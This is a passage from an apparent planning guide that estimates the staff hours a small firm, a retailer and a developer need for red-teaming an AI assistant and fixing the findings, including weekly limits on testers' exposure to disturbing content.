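| Urgent fixes | 2 × 4 = 8 | 6 × 8 = 48 | 12 × 40 = 480 |
| **Total for staff** | **114** | **1,100** | **26,800** |
| Outside testers | 1 × 24 = 24 | 2 × 80 = 160 | 4 × 10 people × 40 = 1,600 |

If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the small firm needs about two hours a week, the retailer about two-thirds of one job, and the developer about 17 people. The retailer should split that work among at least four people, because one person couldn't attack the assistant, fix it and then check the fix impartially.

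The limits on disturbing content also affect staffing. In a four-week campaign, the developer's eight testers, each limited to eight hours of such material a week, could spend at most 256 of their 1,280 hours on it. If a new image model needs 500 hours of this testing, the developer should bring in more testers or start earlier rather than raise the limit.

The estimated numbers of findings are the weakest part of these estimates, and the retailer can replace them with its own records after a few months. It should reserve time for fixing before it books any tests. Its staff need 180 + 360 + 48 = 588 hours a year to deal with findings, compared with 472 for red-teaming. If the programmers can spare only 300 hours, the retailer could drop one of its own campaigns and have those testers help clear scan findings. It could also reduce the work, for example by removing packages the assistant doesn't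 need.
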